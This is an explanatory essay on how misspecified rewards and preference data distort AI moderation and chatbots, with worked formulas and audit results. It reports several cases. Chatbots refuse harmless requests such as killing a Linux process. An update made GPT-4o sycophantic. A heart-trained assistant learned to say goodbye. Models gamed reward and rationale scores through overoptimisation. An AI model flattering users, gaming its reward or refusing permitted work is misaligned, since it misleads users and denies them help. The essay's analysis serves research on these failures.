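Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the output and $q$ is the probability that the output really is acceptable. The term $s$ is a spurious feature, which the preference data rewards but which has no inherent connection with acceptability in use. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the reward is genuine. For the moderation example, let $q$ be 1 for hateful posts and 0 for jokes, and let $s$ be 1 for hostile wording. Hateful posts score 1 and jokes score $1-\alpha$, so the score of 0.6 in the label failure corresponds to $\alpha = 0.4$.

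A reward that mostly reflects true value can still favor a bad answer. In a numerical example by Gans, the reward gives true value a weight of $\alpha = 0.6$ and a spurious score the remaining 0.4. A chatbot gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Yet across the answers the chatbot normally gives, the correlation between reward and true value is about 0.88. A designer who checked only that correlation would miss the error, which would cause trouble once a policy began to search for high rewards.

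The decomposition by itself is barely an assumption, because for any reward and any $\alpha$ below 1, some choice of $s$ makes the equation true. It becomes a testable claim only when somebody names the spurious feature. For chatbots, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* names verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. In moderation, the obvious candidates are hostile wording and dialect.

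Moya and colleagues work out when such a feature gets weight. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, so that the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. To apply their result to moderation, suppose that raters see two posts and choose the more hateful one. Let $\mu_c$ be the average amount by which the chosen post exceeds the other in actual hatred, and $\mu_s$ the average amount by which it exceeds the other in hostile wording. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two differences, with both scaled so that their average square is 1. For one genuine and one spurious feature, the solution in the paper reduces to

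$$w_s \;\propto\; \frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $w_s$ is the weight on hostile wording.

If raters respond to hatred alone and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, hostile wording wins comparisons only because it accompanies hatred. Then $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$ and the weight on wording is zero. If raters also react to the wording, $\mu_s$ is larger and the weight is positive, as in the label failure. If the model has no feature for hatred, the $\mu_c$ term disappears and the prediction depends on wording alone, as in the capacity failure. The formula for the weight does not include the number of comparisons, so more feedback from the same raters gives a better estimate of the same wrong weight. Moya and colleagues prove this for a model that is linear in its features and has small score differences. Their experiments with neural networks and language models show the same pattern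 outside those limits.

Balancing the data so that hostile wording is equally common in chosen and rejected posts sets $\mu_s$ to zero but leaves $-\rho\mu_c$, so the model would start to treat hostile wording as a sign of harmlessness. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which applies similar ideas to teaching models new facts, acknowledges the general problem that cancelling the average bias does not remove the bias that arises through the correlation.

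### Dialect as a measured case

Changing a spurious feature while keeping the meaning fixed shows directly how much the feature affects the score. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects* for the dialect discussed in the previous section, which they call African American Language. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, and others call standard American English, in 17 reward models that had done well on a public benchmark.

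The benchmark consists of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. Mire and colleagues removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items. They translated the prompts and replies into African American Language with two rule-based programs, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A reward model was right if it gave the better reply the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a reply that gave a number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

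A second test compared the scores of the two versions of each reply. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt itself was in African American Language, so training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for answering such users in a dialect other than their own.

The preference was not consistent on human-written text. Mire and colleagues also had 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, with mainstream versions written by people. On these pairs, the effect ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of the mainstream version to 0.65 in favour of African American Language. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language and two favoured neither. This test is also unlike normal use of a reward model, because the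 models had to score the tweets without a prompt. But the machine translations were not fully natural. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the spelling program's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and only 3.01 for sounding natural, so clumsy text could explain some of the lower scores for the dialect.

The drop in accuracy is the firmer result. Mire and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from a lack of African American Language in the training data, which is a different problem from biased labels. They did not examine the raters, so their study can't separate the two causes. The study also concerns chatbot reward models. Sap and colleagues provide more direct evidence for moderation, having found that raters judge tweets in the dialect more harshly when nobody mentions the dialect.

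### Taking a known spurious feature out of the reward

Once designers can name a spurious feature, they can try to stop the reward from depending on it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for length, because raters tend to prefer longer answers and policies exploit the habit. Their reward model takes ordinary comparisons, with no extra labels, and produces two scores for each answer, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Training fits the sum of the two to the raters' choices and adds a second term to the loss:

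$$\big|\operatorname{corr}(r^Q, L)\big| - \operatorname{corr}(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. The term is smallest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is unrelated to it. The designers then discard $r^L$ and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone. According to *ODIN*, this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length and gives better policies than subtracting a penalty for length during reinforcement learning.

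The method needs a feature that a program can measure, and it works well only if a good reward should be uncorrelated with that feature. That assumption is reasonable for length but not for hostile wording, which accompanies real hatred far more often than not. Making a moderation model's score unrelated to hostile wording would remove much of the best evidence for detecting hate speech.

Ties avoid this problem by comparing only outputs of equal merit. A tie is a pair that differs in the spurious feature and in nothing that matters, much like the paired texts in the dialect study. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add such pairs to the training data and pick the "winner" of each at random. If $m$ is the difference between the model's two scores, the average loss on a tie is

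$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Each tie therefore pulls the two scores together, and the ordinary comparisons keep teaching the model what does matter. In the hotel experiment, ties made the difference between 64.20% and 86.70%.

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both outputs equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest gap between the two scores. They then train a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties, without changing the loss function. With the spurious link reversed, a small language model trained with 500 selected ties chose the right hotel 92.1% of the time, against 74.6% with ties picked at random. In a second task, the safe answer was always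 the better one, and it usually had more emojis than the other answer in training but fewer in the test. Selection raised accuracy there from 59.3% to 68.4%. The advantage shrinks as the selected set approaches the whole pool, so the main benefit is that the method needs fewer ties.

The researchers could make these ties because they had planted the spurious features themselves. They swapped seven irrelevant fields in a hotel's profile, or deleted the emojis. *Style-Debiased DPO* finds its ties automatically, by scoring whether two answers state the same fact in different styles. Neither approach transfers easily to sarcasm. A tie for the taxi-driver joke would pair it with a post that is milder in tone but equally harmless, and somebody has to judge that harmlessness. A rater who takes the joke for hate speech will get that wrong too. One participant in a discussion of *Tie training can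 make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the first tie paper, accepts this limit. Ties cannot take a model beyond the judgement used to make them, but if that judgement is more careful than the one behind the ordinary labels, they can still reduce the model's reliance on whatever fooled the quicker raters.

For moderation, this suggests having the most careful raters make a few hundred ties while they can see the thread, and leaving most labels unchanged. These ties could help with a label failure, where the model can already recognise the jokes. They would do harm in a capacity failure, because a model with no feature except hostile wording would learn to ignore the wording and, with nothing to use in its place, lose its ability to find hate speech.

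## What training against the reward adds

A reward model may score removing a joke only slightly above leaving it up. A policy trained on that score can still end up removing almost every such joke, because training reinforces the higher-scoring choice each time it comes up. How far the policy shifts depends largely on how heavily training penalises it for moving away from its starting point.

### From a 60–40 split to a rule

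Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the untrained policy responds to post $x$ with output $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation: the condition holds only when $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is the same for every output, and rearranging gives

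$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer to remove a certain kind of joke and 40% prefer to leave it up. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. If the policy starts out removing half of these jokes, its odds of removing one after training are $e^{0.405/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy removes 60% of the jokes, matching the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy removes 98%.

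The objective shows why. Going from 50% removal to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20, and the KL divergence of that move is about 0.61. At $\beta = 1$ the move costs three times what it earns. At $\beta = 0.1$ it costs 0.06 and is well worth making. (The value of $\beta$ means nothing apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

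This sharpening is useful when most raters are right. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy removes a joke less than 2% of the time if only 40% of raters would remove it. Much like a very large panel of raters, sharpening turns a majority into near-certainty, even when the majority is wrong. With the error rates assumed earlier for those panels, a policy at $\beta = 1$ does no better than a single rater, getting 87.5% of posts right and removing 300 of the 500 jokes. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gets 95.1% right but removes about 491 of the jokes.

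The result also depends on the policy's starting point. If the policy already removes 90% of posts with hostile wording, the same 60–40 preference raises that to 93% at $\beta = 1$ rather than lowering it to 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this as a bias inherited from the untrained model, and warns that if the starting policy is lopsided enough, the trained policy can discard minority opinions altogether. Without the penalty, this happens from any starting point. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the policy then always gives the highest-scoring output, however narrow its lead, which is known as preference collapse.

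### When a higher score stops meaning better behaviour

When a model has only two possible actions, training can at worst make it pick the wrong one every time. A chatbot has a vast number of possible outputs, and a few of them score well for bad reasons. These may be so rare at the start of training that nobody has seen them.

Gans's example of three chatbot answers, in which a spurious feature gives the worst answer the highest reward, shows what happens. Before training, the chatbot's answers have an average true value of 0.743. Gans proves that this average falls towards 0.4, the value of the worst answer, as the penalty shrinks, even though the reward tracked true value closely at the start. Filling in the steps between with the formula above gives:

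| $\beta$ | Share of worst answer | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training exploits the large reward differences first. The best answer's reward is 0.14 higher than the middling one's, so moderate pressure moves probability from the middling answer to the best one, and the chatbot improves. The worst answer's lead of 0.02 begins to matter only under much stronger pressure. The reward then rises by another few per cent while the true value more than halves, so somebody watching only the reward would think the run was still going well.

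Overoptimisation is training against a learned reward past the point where a higher score still means better behaviour. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

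They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level by $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held.

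Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but the gap between its reward and its gold score was about the same as the smaller policy's.

The penalty, though popular, worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the start, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues allow that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, says that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance.

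Their paper also shows why simple random errors in the reward are not enough to explain the downturn. If the reward is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, part of the optimisation favours outputs whose noise happens to be high. The true score then rises more slowly than the reward, but it keeps rising. Since the gold scores in the experiments eventually fell, the reward models' errors must have been of a different kind. Possibilities include noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and errors that get worse on outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

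The location of a reward model's errors matters more than their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by reversing a reward over part of its range. When the reward ranked the best answers in reverse order, performance looked acceptable near the starting policy but collapsed as the policy moved away. A reward that ranked the best answers correctly was enough to guide training. Checking a reward model on ordinary outputs therefore tests it where errors do the least harm.

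Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that overoptimisation can begin before training has finished its first pass through the data.

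Training against a written rubric can also raise the reward while making the model worse. In a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the rubric score used as the reward kept climbing to 72%, while the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

More feedback does raise the ceiling, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

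$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A designer should therefore let the policy move further as the number of comparisons, $M$, grows, but only in line with the logarithm of $M$. Tests of the dependence on $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well in several settings. This 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

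Their result also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. But those errors were random, and the probability of each one depended on the gold model's scores. When raters' errors are systematic, more comparisons would let a policy optimize the wrong reward further, with less risk of a collapse that might alert somebody.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that true performance under an imperfect reward does not always rise and then fall. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that it can also improve throughout, decline from the outset, or decline and then recover. In the 60–40 example, performance on the misread jokes declines from the outset. Every step away from the even start removes more of them, so there is no good point to stop, while accuracy over all 10,000 posts rises because most of the posts are hateful.

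### User approval as the reward

Two companies have published results from training chatbots on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's assistant, which lets users leave a heart on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts and added it to two existing rewards, for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

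| | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, against no weight | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, against no weight | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" (0.72% with no weight) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. In one exchange it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since a question keeps the conversation going.

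Before any of this, the reward model had looked excellent. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained on hearts, so the test showed only that the reward could predict them when no model was pursuing them. As it happens the prediction held up afterwards too, because hearts did rise. The fault was in the signal: people were leaving hearts for warmth and farewells, and the designers wanted satisfaction. A more accurate model of hearts would have had the same fault. (The helpfulness figures come from another reward model, so they are themselves an estimate.)

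OpenAI's case was larger, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

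The formula for the trained policy shows how a modest change of weights could do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With a weight of 0.5 on the thumbs feedback, the candid answer's combined reward is 0.05 higher. At 0.7, the flattering answer's is 0.05 higher. If the policy was equally likely to give either answer before training, and $\beta = 0.02$, this change of weight takes it from 92% candid answers to 92% flattering ones.

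Almost none of OpenAI's checks caught the update's sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

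OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. Meta's experiment is better evidence that approval was the cause, because only the weight on approval varied. OpenAI's trial was a poor check on the effect of users' approval, because that approval was used both to train the model and to pick the trial's winner.

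### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot's closest equivalent to removing a joke is refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. In an example Lambert gives from the early chat models, a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and the chatbot declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1, a model from late 2023, declined a similar request about Python processes. Like hostile wording in a joke, the word "kill" often accompanies something harmful, and the model reacts to it even when the request is harmless.

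By the same 60–40 arithmetic, if 60% of raters comparing two replies to such a request chose the refusal as the safer one, a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ from an even start would refuse 98% of the time. It is uncertain whether the early refusals arose this way. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, because the developers' guidelines for collecting data set the balance between safety and usefulness, and the model's standing instructions also played a part. On that view, the models did roughly what the feedback rewarded, and the refusals would be a plain case of misspecification that optimisation made more consistent.

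Researchers responded with tests made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous. An early one was XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. Lambert reports that refusals of such requests have since become less prominent as developers settled on a narrower set of harms, but gives no rates. A fall in complaints is also weak evidence about rarer phrasings, for the same reason that high overall accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on jokes.

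Feedback from users may instead teach a chatbot to refuse too little. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model sometimes penalised correct refusals, since people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to preserve those refusals. If a chatbot also learns from safety raters, who may teach it to refuse too much, a fairly small difference in weight between the two sources can decide which error it makes.

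### Does any of this apply to a plain classifier?

Many moderation models are ordinary classifiers that are not trained against a reward model, so one could object that overoptimisation is a problem for chatbots and not for these classifiers.

The sharpening still happens, at the threshold. A score of 0.6 expresses real doubt, but as in the label failure, a threshold of 0.5 removes every joke that gets it. The result is the same as for a policy with no penalty at all, which is harsher than the 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. Gans gives the rule for setting the threshold. If a wrongful removal costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ and a missed hateful post costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, the platform should flag a post when its probability is at least

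$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

If the platform considers removing a joke and missing a hateful post equally bad, the threshold for removal is 0.5. The jokes scored at 0.6 stay up only if it considers removing a joke more than 1.5 times as bad as missing a hateful post.

The classifier's one advantage is that it keeps the 0.6 score. If a platform changes its mind about how harmful each kind of mistake is, it can move the threshold the same day. A policy trained at a low $\beta$ just removes the post, and recovering the uncertainty means retraining the policy or going back to the reward model. Gans recommends a similar separation for chatbots where practical, keeping the generator broad and using a scorer to choose among its answers. The scorer can then be changed later, but this is best-of-$n$ sampling, and Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation there too.

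What a classifier escapes is the search for strange outputs. It scores posts that people have written and cannot invent a fourth kind of answer that happens to please the reward. (People who post hate speech may do some searching of their own, rewording a post until it gets through. That produces missed hate speech more than wrongly removed jokes.)

The exemption does not extend to language models that moderate by writing out their reasoning, such as the ones Liu and colleagues trained at Meta with a reward that partly graded the reasoning. Such a model can raise its score by changing what it writes without making better decisions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which a revised prompt raised a model's rationale-alignment score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the right vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects had not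 improved. A moderation model under similar pressure could learn to cite the content rules fluently while still removing the same jokes.

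## How often harmless posts are flagged

To measure how often moderation models flag harmless sarcasm, researchers need posts that people have labelled separately for sarcasm and for hate speech. *SarcasTraps*, the Turkish test set that includes the taxi-driver entry, has 107 harmless sarcastic posts and enough others to compare them with. Audits of commercial moderation services are far larger but don't single out sarcasm. They show how often the services flag other harmless posts that look hateful.

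### Sarcasm in Turkish posts

Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected entries from Ekşi Sözlük between April and June 2026. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees, and opened those whose framing made hostility to a group likely. They would skip a title like "Syrian cuisine" but might open one about an influx of Syrians. They kept only the hateful or sarcastic passage from some longer entries. The final set has 124 harmless literal entries, 107 harmless sarcastic ones, 154 hateful literal ones and 94 hateful sarcastic ones.

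Two of the three raters were the researchers themselves. All three labelled the entries independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled the remaining five by majority vote. Their independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters often disagreed about what was sarcastic, even though they were native speakers who knew the site and the purpose of the study.

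The researchers tested six models. Two were general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which received a definition of hate speech but no training examples. The other four were fine-tuned encoders, smaller models that output a label instead of text. The researchers made them by training BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa separately on each of two older Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues.

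The paper doesn't give false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its precision and recall figures. On the sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.819, so it flagged 77 of the 94 hateful ones. Its precision was 0.566, which means those 77 were 56.6% of about 136 flags. The other 59 flags were on harmless entries, so it wrongly flagged 55% of the 107 harmless ones. The same calculation gives 64 wrongly flagged entries for Llama. These counts match the paper's error analysis, in which at least one of the two models wrongly flagged 77 harmless sarcastic entries and both wrongly flagged 46. Counting those 46 twice gives 123 errors, which is also the sum of 59 and 64.

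The table shows the share of each kind of entry that each model flagged. The two columns for harmless entries are calculated from the published results, and the encoders' figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model (training data) | Harmless literal | Harmless sarcastic | Hateful literal | Hateful sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 55% | 99% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 60% | 98% | 76% |
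| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 15% | 14% | 79% | 37% |
| BERTurk (Mayda) | 20% | 23% | 82% | 40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 9% | 9% | 68% | 29% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 14% | 27% | 66% | 32% |

Sarcasm doesn't make every model flag more harmless posts. The two encoders trained on SU-HS flagged harmless sarcasm no more often than harmless literal posts. Their main failure was missing sarcastic hate. They and the other two encoders all missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, often because the hostility took the form of mock praise or an implied threat. The language models, by contrast, often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate speech.

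All six models were worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones when the posts were sarcastic. GPT-4.1 flagged hateful posts 73 percentage points more often than harmless ones when both were literal, but only 27 points more often when both were sarcastic. For XLM-RoBERTa trained on the Mayda data, the gap shrank from about 50 points to about 5, which is little better than flagging sarcastic posts at random. A platform that replaced an encoder with a language model could therefore both catch much more sarcastic hate and remove many more harmless sarcastic posts.

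The training data may also matter. The Mayda dataset had a third label, "offensive", for posts that were rude but not hateful, and the researchers left those posts out. An encoder trained on the rest would have few examples of rude but harmless posts and could learn to treat rude wording as hate. That would explain why XLM-RoBERTa's false positive rate doubled on sarcasm with this dataset but stayed about the same with the other dataset. But BERTurk's rose by only about 4 points on the same data, so the explanation is tentative.

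These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of a whole platform, because the researchers chose titles where hate was likely. With only 107 harmless sarcastic entries, chance alone could also move GPT-4.1's 55% by about 9 points either way. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so newer models may do better. The study measured the errors but did not trace their cause. None of the six models was trained on the site's user reports or appeals. The encoders were trained on raters' labels, but the researchers did not check how those raters had labeled sarcasm. A missing thread title can't explain the encoders' errors, because they received the title with each entry.

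### Harmless posts that look hateful

Software engineers use functional tests to check one ability of a program at a time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to hate speech detection in *HateCheck*. They asked 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, and wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short posts in all. Eleven of the tests consist of harmless posts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" in place of "I hate immigrants".

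One of the systems they tested was Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. It wrongly flagged 72% of posts with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves. It also flagged 84% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and 96% of those that negated a hateful statement, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. It flagged only 2% of posts with harmless swearing. The test closest to the taxi-driver joke uses insults to groups that hate speech rules don't protect, such as "Artists are parasites to our society", and Perspective flagged 37% of those.

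A second commercial system, SiftNinja, flagged nothing in several of the harmless tests, but only because it flagged so little overall, catching just 8% of plain statements of hatred. Yet it flagged 81% of the reclaimed slurs, so it seems to have relied mostly on particular words.

*HateCheck* has no test for humour. Röttger and colleagues wanted every post to have an undisputed label, and the people they interviewed disagreed on when a joke is hateful, which one called "a value judgment thing". Leaving out humour makes the results easier to trust, but it excludes the posts that raters find hardest, so a model could pass every test and still remove most sarcastic posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but had to drop reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

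### Audits of commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective and four other services that companies can use to moderate text. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries, drawn from four datasets in which half the posts were hateful. The false positive rates were:

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
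|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% | 58% | 50% | 77% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16% | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% | 17% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 1% | 3% | 22% | 42% |

The share of harmless posts that a service flags can vary widely between test datasets. Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written posts whose hate is implicit, and 42% in HateXplain, which has short posts with explicit language. However, it also missed 75% of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, so its low rate of wrongful flags there came with poor detection.

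To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues calculated how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision and then sorted 928 false positives by hand. Depending on the service, 6–27% of these errors were neutral sentences that merely contained a word for a group, such as "gay" or "Jews". Slurs accounted for 5–23%, counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech) for 6–9%, reclaimed words for up to 10%, and ordinary profanity for only 2–6%. In one set of 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, so it would probably flag a joke in a thread about Jews too.

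Some of these apparent errors may be correct flags. For 2–13% of the coded cases, the researchers thought the post was hateful and the dataset's label was wrong, and they were unsure about another 9–17%. They discuss sarcasm as a way of disguising hate, but their list of causes has no category for harmless sarcasm, so any jokes among the false positives went into another category or into "unsure".

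The five services return scores, and the companies that use them choose their own thresholds. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a filter in use on the live video site Twitch. Streamers can use it to hold back unwanted chat messages. The researchers opened channels that only they could see, turned AutoMod's hate speech filters to the strictest setting, and had bots post messages from four datasets.

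AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate varied by dataset, from 2% on ToxiGen to 41% on DynaHate, whose messages were designed to fool hate speech classifiers. About 73% of the false positives on DynaHate contained profanity. That figure alone doesn't prove that profanity caused them, because the correctly passed messages may have contained profanity just as often.

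Two smaller experiments give better evidence that AutoMod relies on particular words. In the first, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all of them. In the second, they had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive words or phrases, some educational and some using a term in an empowering way. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's content rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

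AutoMod also seems to assess each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is fairly weak evidence, since unrelated messages might not affect even a filter that uses earlier messages. But if AutoMod does ignore earlier messages, it cannot identify a joke that depends on them.

### How an average hides the problem

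Most of the posts counted in a platform-wide false positive rate are ordinary ones. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 posts, 1% are hateful, 5% are harmless sarcasm, and the rest are ordinary harmless posts. The model catches 90% of the hateful posts, and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary posts and 20% of the sarcastic ones.

| Kind of post | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
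| Hateful | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Ordinary harmless | 940,000 | 1% | 9,400 |
| Harmless sarcasm | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |

The model flags 19,400 of the 990,000 harmless posts, an overall false positive rate of about 2%. It classifies about 98% of all posts correctly. But about half of the wrongly flagged posts are sarcastic, although only one post in twenty is sarcastic overall. Precision is also poor, at about 32%, since only 9,000 of the 28,400 flagged posts are hateful.

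In general, if $\pi_h$, $\pi_o$ and $\pi_s$ are the shares of hateful, ordinary and sarcastic posts, $R$ is recall, and $f_o$ and $f_s$ are the false positive rates on the two harmless kinds, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi_h R}{\pi_h R + \pi_o f_o + \pi_s f_s}$$

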